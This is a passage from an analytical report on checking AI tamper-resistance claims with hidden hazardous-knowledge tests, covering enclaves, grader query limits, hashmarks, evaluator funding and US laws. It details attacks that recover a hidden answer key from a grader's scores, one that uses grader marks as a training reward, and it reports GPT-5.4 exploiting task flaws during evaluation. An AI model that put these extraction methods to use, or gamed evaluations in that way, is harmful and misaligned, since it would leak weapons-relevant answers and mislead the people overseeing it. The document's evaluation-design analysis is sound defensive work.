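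A grader that runs inside the enclave has to fit in protected memory, and a service that wanted to use another company's closed model would need an arrangement like the Gemini pilot's. OpenAI graded its long-form biology questions with o1-preview, its own closed model. The attestation also has to cover the grader's weights, prompt and settings, because a change to any of them could change the marks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adds that the evidence depends on an up-to-date list of approved software hashes.

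An enclave can't attest to a human grader's judgement. A biologist could sign her grades with a personal key, but readers would then have to trust her.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Researchers have found attacks on several kinds of hardware enclave, although Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip's manufacturer to break an enclave's guarantees. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical tampering from their analysis, along with side channels, which are clues such as timing that let an attacker infer secrets.

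This makes it hard to decide who should host a hazardous test. If the developer runs the enclave on its own machines, it has physical access to the chip meant to stop it from cheating. If another organization hosts the enclave, a flaw in the chip could expose the answer key. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different makers so that readers can rely on whichever they trust, but they acknowledge that a flaw in any one enclave could then leak the test.

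The public log helps expose selective reporting. Each enclave posts a record when it starts, so a developer that withheld a bad result would leave an entry with no score. But the developer has both the model and the test, so it could first run the test on ordinary computers, which the log would not record.

The largest gap is in the evaluation rather than the hardware. South and colleagues write that an attested evaluation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". An enclave can show that a particular program scored a particular model on a particular test, even if all three are poor. TAR's original scores would have passed every check described here, because Tamirisa and colleagues reported them accurately and the weakness was in the attacks. An enclave would also sign results scored with an answer key that rejects a quarter of correct responses.

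An expert still has to read the answer key to find errors in it. A commitment makes her review more useful by letting her confirm that the enclave used the same file. The enclave could also encrypt the model's responses for a second authorised grader, who could then regrade exactly what the first one saw.

The best way to expose a weak attack is to let other people try their own. If the enclave accepted tampered weights from anyone and signed a score for each submission, an outsider who submitted a copy scoring 55% would show that the developer's 30% came from a weak attack.

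## What a hidden grader reveals to those who query it

An enclave or grading service that accepts submissions from anyone lets outsiders expose a weak attack. It also lets them query the hidden test repeatedly, and every score depends on the answers that the test's holder wants to protect. Outsiders learn almost nothing about those answers from a single score of 30%, but they can work out which responses are correct from two hundred scores. Whether they can do this depends on how many scores they get, how exact the scores are, and what they can change between submissions.

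### Working out the marks from the total

In the invented example, the outsider has the 200 questions and 200 responses from her tampered copy, but she doesn't know which responses are correct. Suppose a service marks them and returns only the total. She submits all 200 and gets 60. Then she resubmits them with the first response left blank. If the total falls to 59, that response was correct, and if it stays at 60, it was wrong. She repeats this for each of the other responses, and after 201 submissions in all she knows every mark. She now has 60 verified answers to hazardous questions, even though the service never sent her a reference answer.

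She can learn the marks faster by blanking two responses at a time. The total then falls by 0, 1 or 2, and she needs another submission only when it falls by 1. With 30% of the responses correct, that happens for about 42% of the pairs, so she needs about 143 submissions in all. No method could be guaranteed to reveal all 200 marks in fewer than 23 submissions, because each total between 0 and 200 carries too little information. But she may care about only one response, such as the answer to a step she could not solve, and checking that takes two submissions.

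Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, did something similar in a real contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Contestants had to sort medical scans into three categories by giving a probability for each category. The site returned only the log-loss over all 512 test scans, which is an average penalty for giving the right category a low probability. Whitehill chose his probabilities for six scans so that each possible combination of their categories would produce a different score. He gave the other unknown scans equal probabilities for all three categories, which made their share of the score predictable, and worked out the six categories from the result. The site allowed five submissions a day, and after 98 submissions he had all 512 categories and ranked fourth of 848, without training a model to read the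 scans.

A count of correct responses leaks information more slowly than log-loss, so a service should not score responses by how confident the model is in them. Open-ended hazardous questions also help the defender, because an outsider who learns that a paragraph is wrong still doesn't know the right answer, whereas Whitehill had only three categories to choose from for each scan.

But she can have the model try again. Suppose it answers a question correctly once in 20 attempts. Without a grader, she can't pick out the correct answer from 19 confident wrong ones. With a grader, she can submit new attempts until the total rises. She can also replace all 140 wrong responses at once and look for the new correct ones only if the total goes up.

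### The grader as a training signal

An attacker could also use the hidden grader's marks as the reward for training a model with reinforcement learning. Without those marks, the attacker would need an expert or an answer key to recognise correct answers to hazardous questions. The trained model might then answer questions that are not on the test, which would make it more useful to the attacker than a list of 200 answers.

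The risk that an attacker will train a model on a hidden grader's marks depends on how much the grader returns. Reinforcement learning usually takes many thousands of marked responses. A service that marked each response separately, without limit, could supply enough for a training run, but five total scores a year would be too few. With only 200 questions, the model might also memorise the answers that earned a reward. An attacker with fewer queries could instead collect answers the grader had marked correct and fine-tune the model on those.

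Honest users can also adapt to a hidden test, by keeping the best of many attacks or tuning a safeguard to the tested questions. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting. Most of the theory about protecting hidden tests deals with this problem rather than theft of the answers.

### Publishing the answers in hashed form

In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a test that needs no grader. Experts and an auditor build a hashmark, which is a benchmark with public questions and hashed answers.

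1. Each expert writes questions and answers, hashes the answers, and sends the auditor the questions and the hashes.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the hashes. The experts answer those they are confident about and hash their answers in the same way.
3. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered, or on which their hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions in plain text, with the hashed answers.

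The auditor can check that experts agree without seeing any answers. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its responses on their own computer and counting the matches.

This also means nobody can limit or record the guesses. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function of the kind used to protect stored passwords. He gives settings at which one core of an ordinary processor computes about one hash a minute. An honest tester with 200 responses would wait 3 hours and 20 minutes. An attacker trying 10,000 chemical names on one question would need about a week on one core, but could rent 100 cores and finish in under two hours.

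The second defence, called salting, combines each answer with the text of its question before hashing. The same answer then has a different hash under every question, so an attacker can't compute one table of hashes and use it on the whole test.

An answer has to be short because changing one character changes the whole hash. It also has to be hard to guess because an attacker can try every likely candidate. Bricman suggests asking for a chemical's standard name or its structure in a standard notation. An attacker could find the answer to a yes-or-no question in at most two guesses, and to a four-option multiple-choice question in at most four.

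One weakness Bricman acknowledges is that a model that rarely gets a question right on its first attempt can still produce a list of plausible answers, which an attacker can hash in order of likelihood. At a minute each, a hundred guesses take less than two hours. He replies that the aim is to make guessing require a lot of computation, and that a model whose hundredth guess is right already had some of the knowledge. That is a fair point about the model, but the attacker still gains by learning which guess is right.

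He also considers a future scheme that would reveal only the number of correct answers. He points out that an attacker could change one answer and see whether the number fell, which works the same way as blanking a response. He concludes that hiding more of the knowledge while still letting people verify it is difficult.

The questions can draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman suggests mixing in less sensitive questions as false leads, but this makes the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions concern serious hazards, a model could score 90% and get every hazard question wrong. A developer can also invent its score, as it can with a commitment.

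Hashing does not suit open-ended answers, because two virologists could describe the same working procedure in different words and their hashes would not match. A hashmark would mark nearly every correct paragraph wrong, so a safeguard would seem to work even if tampering had defeated it. Experts could break a procedure into short facts and hash each one, but that would test whether the model knows the parts, not whether it can put them in order or notice a mistake. The long-form questions that OpenAI used on gpt-oss need a grader who can understand the answers.

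### What limits cost honest users

A service that uses a reader as its grader controls every query, so it can limit the number of submissions, which is the simplest protection. The limit has to cover the whole life of the test, because Whitehill stayed within his daily limit and still recovered everything. Five totals cannot reveal all 200 marks, although they can confirm a few answers that the outsider picks in advance.

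A limit on submissions leaves an honest outsider little chance to tune her attack on the private questions. A search like *TamperBench*'s takes 360 runs per model, so a user with five submissions would have to do most of it on public proxy questions. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) describes this problem in biomedical contests, where tight limits and coarse scores also keep contestants from improving their models.

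Rounding scores harms honest users less but gives little protection by itself. Suppose the service rounds to the nearest five percentage points, so that any total from 55 to 64 correct responses out of 200 appears as 30%. Blanking one response usually leaves the reported score unchanged, but the outsider can blank more until it drops to 25%, which happens when the total falls from 55 to 54. A binary search finds that point in about eight submissions. From there, blanking or restoring one more response changes the reported score if and only if that response is correct. Rounding therefore adds only about eight submissions to her original 201. Honest users lose almost nothing, since a score of 30% on 200 questions already has a margin of error of more than six points.

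*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for log-loss. Its attacks recover every label in a small number of queries, even when the scores are rounded or have errors added. The paper suggests scoring each submission on a random part of the test but doesn't say how large that part should be. Whitehill showed in simulation that using the same part every time is not enough.

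A delay in returning scores also needs a submission limit. The outsider could prepare all 201 submissions in advance and send them on the same day, because none depends on an earlier score. At one submission a week, the same attack would take almost four years. A researcher who wants to check a safeguard soon after its release would find that limit almost as frustrating as a refusal.

Vetting users screens out people who want the answers to cause harm, but it doesn't protect against honest mistakes or stolen accounts. It also excludes people who might find faults. SecureBio reserves the right to change or decline an evaluation when the protections against harmful use are inadequate.

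A service could prevent the blanking attack by keeping the questions private too and accepting only weights, since outsiders could not then blank their answers to chosen questions. An outsider could still train copies of a model that refuse to discuss one virus and see how far the total score falls, but that would reveal roughly how many correct answers concerned the virus, not which ones. The service would need the hardware to run every submission, and outsiders could not check the questions for faults.

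### The Ladder

Theorists have asked how to reuse a hidden test without letting people overfit to it. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, propose a rule for competition leaderboards that is easy to state. The grader reports a new score only if it beats the user's previous best by at least a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. They write it in terms of loss, which here is the share of questions that a model gets wrong. If R(f) is the loss of the new submission, R′ is the last reported loss and η is the margin, then the grader reports

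R(f), rounded to the nearest multiple of η, if R(f) < R′ − η, and R′ otherwise.

The rule suits a tamper-resistance test, where the strongest attack so far matters most. It also defeats the simple form of the blanking attack. Once the outsider has scored 60 correct answers, every submission with a blank scores 60 or less, and the grader keeps repeating the old result. She could instead start with an empty submission and add responses one at a time. With a margin of five points, or ten questions, the reported score would change only when she reached 11, 21, 31, 41 and 51 correct answers. Each change would confirm the response that caused it, so she would learn five answers for certain instead of 60.

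However, a second account would give her a new ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

Blum and Hardt prove that, after t submissions on a test of n questions, the probability that the reported best differs from the true best by more than ε + η is at most

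exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) · log(4t/η) + 1).

The true best is the lowest loss that any of the submissions would have on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, t, so a large test can stay accurate over many submissions. But with a test of 200 questions, 200 submissions and 95% confidence, the best choice of η (about 17 points) guarantees only that the reported best is within 59 percentage points of the true best. Guaranteeing 10 points would take about 37,000 questions.

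In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder did much better than its worst-case guarantee. They attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels by submitting random guesses, keeping those that scored well, and combining them by majority vote. Ordinary score reporting made the combined guess look far better than chance, while the Ladder showed only a small bias. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method.

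Small tests are also a weak point in practice. Chaibub Neto and colleagues generated 120 records with 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome, and split the records about equally into training, leaderboard and final sets. Their attack submitted one variable at a time, kept the last one that changed the Ladder's reported score, and repeated. After ten rounds, the leaderboard showed an error of about 0.4 for a model whose real error should have been close to 1, the error of a useless model. They assumed unlimited submissions. They propose reporting an average over random resamplings of the test items instead of the exact score, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

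### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, a method that uses a public set of data to protect a private one. The public set can be a collection of proxy questions.

1. The grader scores the submitted model on both the public and the private questions.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold T, plus some random noise, the grader returns the public score. The user learns only that the private score is close to it.
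3. If they differ by more, the grader returns the private score with random noise added, and subtracts one from a budget, B.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the grader stops answering.

Thresholdout's guarantee covers a very large number of queries, provided that few of them show a gap. But for 200 queries, an error of at most 10 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 1.5 million private questions, even with the smallest possible budget. It guarantees nothing for a private set of 200 questions. Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof are not meant for direct use. They used looser settings in an experiment with 10,000 private data points whose labels were random, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Ordinary reuse of the private data produced a reported accuracy of over 63%, while Thresholdout gave a valid estimate.

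The accuracy guarantee fails for a small test, but Thresholdout also satisfies differential privacy, which bears more directly on hazardous answers because it limits how much the replies can depend on any one item in the private set. The limit is 2B/(σn), where B is the budget, σ is the scale of the noise, and n is the number of items. With 200 questions, noise that averages two percentage points, and a budget of four, the limit is 2. Whatever the outsider submits, the replies can then multiply the odds that her guess at one answer is right by at most e², or about 7.4, if the other answers contain no clue to it. A 5% chance of being right could rise to 28% at most, whereas she could have used two exact totals to find out whether the guess was right.

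Honest users would lose access to the test long before they lost much accuracy, since the noise is smaller than the test's own margin of error. The grader would have to retire the test after a handful of private scores, because a budget of 20 would allow the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000, which is no protection. All users would have to share one budget, because they can share what they learn. The budget could last for years if public proxy scores track the private ones closely, but otherwise a few honest users could use it up in a week.

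### How far people have overfitted hidden tests

Machine-learning competitions offer the best record of what people do with repeated access to a hidden test. Kaggle usually splits its test in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part, revealed only at the end, decide the winner. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the split as a way to reduce overfitting to the public part.

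Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private leaderboard scores across 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They found little sign of overfitting. Even among the best submissions, the effects were typically below one percentage point of accuracy. They question whether limiting test reuse makes results more reliable.

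A test of hazardous knowledge is smaller than the tests in most of these contests. Several of the outliers had small tests, including one with 500 examples and one with 418, and the authors suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum. Writing 10,000 open-ended questions about biological weapons would be expensive, and the collection would itself be hazardous.

Individual contestants have also overfitted. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a 2014 contest on Higgs boson data in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on old Kaggle contests, compares the agents' results with the private rankings because submissions had sometimes overfitted the public ones.

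All of these contestants wanted to do well on the private part, so they had a reason not to overfit. Whitehill had no such aim in the first stage, and his rank fell from 4th to 225th when the organisers scored him on items he had not probed. Contest organisers can correct for a leak by ranking people on fresh items, and fresh items would also correct an inflated tamper-resistance score. But anyone who had used the leak to confirm a hazardous answer would still know it.

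There seems to be no grader for hazardous topics that outsiders can query freely, so nobody has comparable evidence about such a grader. SecureBio comes closest, but it runs the tests itself and returns only summary scores. A developer that sent it five versions of a model would get five totals on each test, too few to work out most of the marks on individual answers.

### Evidence that would settle the point

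Researchers could measure the leak without hazardous material. They could write 200 open-ended questions on a harmless but obscure subject, keep the answers private, and run a grader under one set of rules at a time: five exact totals, the Ladder, or a noisy score with a small budget. Skilled attackers would try to confirm as many answers as they could. A second group would use the scores as a reward to train a model, which the researchers would then test on new questions from the same subject. A third group would try to check a true claim and a false claim about a safeguard under the same rules.

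The case for letting vetted outsiders query a hidden grader would be strong if, under some set of rules, the attackers confirmed only a few answers, the trained model did no better on new questions, and the honest group could still tell the false claim from the true one. If no set of rules achieved all three, outsiders would have to tune their attacks on public questions and use the private test only once, for a final score. That would work well only if public and private scores agreed closely after tampering.

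## Who pays the grader, who grants access and who approves the report

Query limits protect a hidden test from the people who submit to it, but readers also need a reason to trust whoever holds the test. The case for a trusted third party assumes that outsiders are less biased than developers. However, developers often pay those outsiders, decide when they can start and approve what they publish. The second disagreement among the four views is whether outside graders are independent enough to be believed when developers are not.

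### What a developer can choose when it grades itself

A developer that grades its own safeguard chooses the test, the strength of the attack, when to stop and what to report, so it can get a flattering score without cheating. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that bias can unintentionally affect what experts notice and which evidence they pursue, and that forensic science has had to build safeguards against it. University groups also have a motive to score well, since a defence that works is usually easier to publish than one that fails.

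Keeping a test private makes a slanted choice of questions much harder to detect. Suppose the developer in the invented example removed virology papers from its training data more thoroughly than papers on toxins. The tampered model will then score lower if 150 of the 200 test questions are about viruses than if only 100 are. Anyone can count the questions on each subject in a public test, but readers of a private result know only that there were 200 open-ended biology questions, which is true of both versions. The developer could publish the number of questions per subject, but for some hazards even those counts are too sensitive to release.

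Keeping a test private does less to hide a weak attack, because the developer can still publish the attack recipe. In its May 2026 guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends testing a safeguard with the strongest credible attack the assumed adversary could carry out on a stated budget. A weaker attack supports only a narrower claim, and an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate the danger. An outsider can check a published recipe against this standard without seeing the test questions, but she needs a score to prove that a stronger attack breaks the safeguard.

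A developer can also stop attacking while the score is still rising. OpenAI's guidance cites a UK AISI test in which raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated network attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. OpenAI wants evaluators to call such a score a lower bound. If the developer publishes the score at several budgets, readers can see the rise even when the questions are private.

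A developer can also stop checking the grades once the result suits it. The same guidance describes how METR's tests of GPT-5.4 first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours. A developer that wants a low score has good reason to pay for this kind of review. It has much less reason to search the failures for correct answers that its grader rejected, and nobody else can do so on a private test.

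The developer can also repeat the attack and report the run it prefers. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of four points, the lowest of five runs will on average be nearly five points below the mean, so a tampered model that averages 35% would appear to score about 30%. Outsiders could detect this on a public test by rerunning the attack and getting about 35%, but on a private test only the developer knows about the other four runs.

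Finally, the developer can choose not to report a result. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Outsiders can run a public test on the released weights themselves, but they may not know that a private test exists.

Outsiders found several of these choices, apparently made in good faith, in the re-examined defences TAR and RepNoise.

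### Who pays an outside grader

An outside grader takes some of these choices away from the developer, but the developer may still pay the grader. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its third-party assessors money or credits for using its models. Some decline, and OpenAI never makes payment depend on the result. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, accepts no funding for other assessments, and discloses in every public report whether it took money.

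A fee that doesn't depend on the result can still influence a grader that hopes for more work. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, use the case of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. They also cite research showing that such incentives bias financial audits in favor of management, but give no measurements of this effect among AI evaluators.

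The comparison with credit ratings is imperfect because banks needed a high rating to sell their securities, while a developer can release an open-weight model with no grade. Graders of these models may therefore face more pressure to be lenient, since a strict one could lose its customers altogether. But they can also work without a customer if somebody else covers their costs.

Graders can also have reasons to be too harsh. An organization that exists to warn people about biological risks may find it easier to raise money when it finds such risks. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators more for a favorable result or for discovering more failures. They also want to keep evaluators from selling advice to the companies they test, just as US law bars financial auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit.

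Evaluators can also have personal ties to AI companies. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, with a large overlap between company staff and the evaluators that companies hire. People in both groups often know each other and think about AI risk in similar ways. A second opinion from the same circle may therefore repeat the first one's mistakes, even if nobody paid for it.

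### Access, time and permission to publish

An evaluator of a closed model needs the developer's permission for each test and may worry about losing access to the next model. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say that an independent evaluator must be free to choose its methods, interpret the results and communicate them without undue influence. They add that it must be able to run and repeat its tests and have the means to keep doing so.

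Open weights make the first condition much easier to meet. A grader that publishes a harsh report on an open-weight model can still download the developer's next one, and risks losing only its access before release. The practical conditions are harder to meet. Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by government AI institutes and found that the institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote tasks and translated test data, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. A university group that can't afford the hardware for a long fine-tuning attack is in a similar position.

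OpenAI says it asked outsiders to review its gpt-oss study because few organizations outside the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to run an attack on that scale. It judged that independent tests would therefore probably not have revealed the worst case. If that is right, most outside graders can grade the results of a strong attack but can't carry one out, so the developer still controls how strong the attack is.

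Testing time is often short. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit evaluator, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 business days. In a week, a grader can fine-tune a model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance* several times, but it has little time to study why an attack failed and build a better one. After an open-weight release, the grader can take as long as it likes, but its result comes too late to stop the release.

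The developer usually decides when testing starts. The Frontier Model Forum says developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This is sensible when a developer wants to learn about its model, but it also lets a developer that expects poor results bring assessors in late.

Nondisclosure agreements can affect what readers learn. OpenAI has published contract excerpts that let assessors publish noncommercial research only after OpenAI reviews it and approves it in writing. The company says it checks for confidential information and factual accuracy. METR was working under similar terms when it removed a passage from its account of the gpt-oss review.

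The excerpts treat unreleased models and their outputs as confidential. One exempts results from versions that OpenAI has made generally available. OpenAI never released the fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss, so if the same terms applied, an assessor would be less free to publish its scores than those of the released weights. Claims about what tampering can recover depend on the fine-tuned copy's scores.

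### AEF-1 and SecureBio's own rules

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organizations that includes SecureBio, published AEF-1, a standard that sets out the terms on which evaluators will work. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, an evaluator needs at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internals. It also needs enough computing power for exploratory tests, enough time for a thorough assessment, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of results. Kalkar and colleagues add that the standard bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family hold shares in it.

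SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and explains how it applies each part. It asks for versions of the model without safety filters or safety training, and says so in its report if its access was too limited. It chooses its methods and writes its own conclusions, and no developer may have financial or organizational control over its work.

Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for it to remove, but they can't have results removed for being unfavorable. SecureBio also withholds hazardous material, which it identifies by using a reference set called BioTIER, consulting people in universities, civil society and government, or both. When it removes something, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions. When it considers publication appropriate, it publishes its own report or statement alongside the company's so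 that the company can't present SecureBio's findings out of context.

These rules could conflict with a contract like the ones OpenAI has published. SecureBio says a company can't hide a bad score, but a company with a right of approval could block the whole report. Neither set of terms covers that case. If the model is open-weight, SecureBio could download the released weights, repeat the test and publish the result without the company's agreement.

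A second difficulty is that SecureBio reports on its own compliance with a standard it helped write. Readers can notice some breaches, such as a report that doesn't mention funding, but they can't tell whether a redaction hid a dangerous protocol or an embarrassing mistake in the answer key.

### Levels of access and of assurance

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues propose a specific level of access for each of these three standards.

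| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Term in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and responses | Minimal | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also some internals, such as activations | Substantial | State of the art |
| AL3 | Everything, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative |

An open-weight release doesn't fit any one level. It gives everyone the model access of AL3, but the developer may disclose no more about its training data, safeguards and internal test results than AL1 requires. This matters to someone checking a tamper-resistance claim because the undisclosed information may include attacks that the developer tried.

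The Code leaves open who is independent enough to use this access. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) shows that in June 2026 its AI Office was still asking experts what independence and qualifications to require of outside evaluators.

Brundage and colleagues propose a different scale, which grades how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the higher levels, auditors rely less on what the company tells them and examine the whole organization instead of mainly one system. The paper recommends AAL-1, which describes the best of current practice, as a baseline for every developer of frontier AI. AAL-2 requires more non-public information and is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Only at AAL-4 could auditors rule out deception that would materially change their conclusions. The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 technically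 and organizationally out of reach for now.

The paper's definition of frontier AI covers systems up to a year behind the state of the art. That would include some open-weight models, since CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. But the levels apply to audits of companies, and a tamper-resistance claim concerns a particular model. Since outsiders mainly lack the grades, an auditor might remove most of the remaining doubt about a score by only regrading the responses, provided that they really came from the model and the attack described. This would cost much less than auditing the whole company.

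Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true. A released model's weights don't change, but a new fine-tuning method could make a correct finding obsolete. Kalkar and colleagues would limit a finding to the exact version tested and require a new review after any derivative change. A tamper-resistance finding has to apply to altered versions, so it would need to state which alterations it covers.

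### Paying graders from a common fund

To make graders independent of developers, Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimated in 2025 at $10 million to $50 million for a top company. The nonprofit would also rotate assessors who had worked with only one company for a set period. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for reporting attempts at interference, and they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding.

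Contributions based on capital spending would bring in little from universities and small companies, which produce many of the published defences, so other contributors would have to pay to grade them. If most of that money came from companies that sell access to closed models, they would be paying for tests of free competing models, and a developer with a bad grade could fairly ask who had chosen to test it.

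Kalkar and colleagues would make contributions compulsory by law. A fund administrator would assign the evaluator, and the company could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay for each completed stage of work, whatever the findings. One precedent is the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and vehicle makers. It has separate committees for research and review. A tampering fund could similarly pay one group to attack a model and another to grade the results.

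Their plan also includes a protected reserve for replication and retesting, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto. If a company disputed a finding, the reserve would pay for a panel of evaluators with no part in the original work to examine it. None of the other proposals comes as close to paying for regrading. The fund would release money according to documented evidence and risk, though, so an outside researcher who doubted a grade could ask for a review but couldn't demand one.

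### Laws and pledges in late 2026

Kalkar and colleagues surveyed American laws and bills as of October 2026. Several concern independent verification organizations, which are outside bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems. The table shows the main measures and two voluntary commitments.

| Measure | Status | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Large frontier developers must have yearly independent audits covering catastrophic risk, starting in 2028 |
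| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | Evaluators can seek state approval, but developers don't have to hire them |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Very large frontier developers would face an assessment by licensed evaluators every six months |
| Embedded evaluators | Pledged by Anthropic and OpenAI, September 2026 | Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees |
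| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Six technology companies promise internal controls and outside auditors |

The Illinois law is the only enacted measure in the table that requires developers to be audited. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of the companies, but Kalkar and colleagues list no authority that would approve them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, the law could create the same conflict of interest as in credit ratings, where issuers pay the agencies that rate them.

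The survey mentions no provision specific to open-weight releases and no right for outsiders to have a private test regraded. The Illinois audits would presumably cover large developers that release weights, since the law applies to developers and their assessments of catastrophic risk. An auditor could then ask how the developer had graded a tampered model. But the law would not give outside researchers a right to see those grades, and it might not cover smaller developers. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and a US state would have trouble enforcing an audit against them.

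The pledges by Anthropic and OpenAI could help more with grading than with access to weights. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could read the answer key and regrade the responses there, so no hazardous material would have to leave the building. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes have already begun over what these evaluators may publish. In an October update, Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", a phrase Kalkar and colleagues consider vague.

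The White House accord is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A promise to appoint an auditor doesn't oblige the company to let that auditor rerun or regrade anything.

Some proposals would protect evaluators from lawsuits. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would give licensed verification organizations immunity except for willful misconduct. It would presumably not protect an unlicensed university researcher who fine-tuned a model to answer weapons questions. Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbors for both good-faith safety research and audits, provided auditors follow established best practices.

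### What would settle the point

People on both sides rely on comparisons with banks and accountants because they have little evidence about AI graders. A direct experiment would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give 200 stored responses from each of ten tampered models to two sets of qualified graders with the same rubric, with the developers paying one set and a neutral fund paying the other.

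If the two sets of graders disagreed on 160 of the 2,000 responses and payment made no difference, each set would be stricter on about 80. A split at least as uneven as 100 to 60 would happen by chance only about once in 500 experiments, so the study could detect a difference of two percentage points between the sets' results. Another set of graders who didn't know which company had made each model would show whether reputation or loyalty also affected the grades.

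That would test the marking but not the choice of attack. To test the choice of attack, researchers could use the record that already exists for released weights. They could collect tamper-resistance claims, note who did the testing, and compare each reported score with the best score that other groups later achieved on public questions with the same amount of computing. If developers' scores were too optimistic by 20 points and outside evaluators' scores by only 5, that would be strong evidence for outside testing. Collecting enough claims would take some years, and the researchers would have to allow for attacks that were unknown at the time.

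Selective publication is the hardest bias to measure, because readers can't tell that an unpublished report exists. Developers and evaluators could make it measurable by registering each assessment when they agree to it, then recording whether the report was published and what changes the developer requested. If unfavorable reports went unpublished more often when the developer had a right of approval, readers would have reason to discount the published ones. If reports were published at the same rate with or without that right, and graders paid by developers were no more lenient than other graders, it would matter much less who paid, and developers could keep funding the graders.

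## Whether a second grader would give the same score

Two graders with no stake in a result can still mark the same answer differently. One biologist might accept a laboratory procedure that leaves out a washing step, because any trained reader would add it, while another rejects it. If such differences are common, a privately graded score depends partly on who graded it. The third disagreement among the four views is over how much this matters. Anyone can regrade the responses to a public test, but only the developer or third party that holds a private test can regrade its responses, unless it gives someone else access. An enclave can prove which grading program ran, but a different program might have given a different score.

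Two graders can disagree about open-ended answers, which come closest to the help someone building a weapon would want. Disagreement is rarely a problem for multiple-choice tests such as WMDP, because a program can compare the chosen options with the correct ones.

### How well graders agree

To develop the automated grader for MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, Maple and colleagues collected 859 responses from 12 models. Nine people independently graded 40 of them, and one person labelled the other 819. The nine graders' agreement on whether a response broke the safety standard was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement was lower on the two questions behind that judgment, at 0.54 for whether the response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and 0.63 for whether it gave practical help. A top score on either question usually makes a response a violation, so two people can reach the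 same verdict for different reasons.

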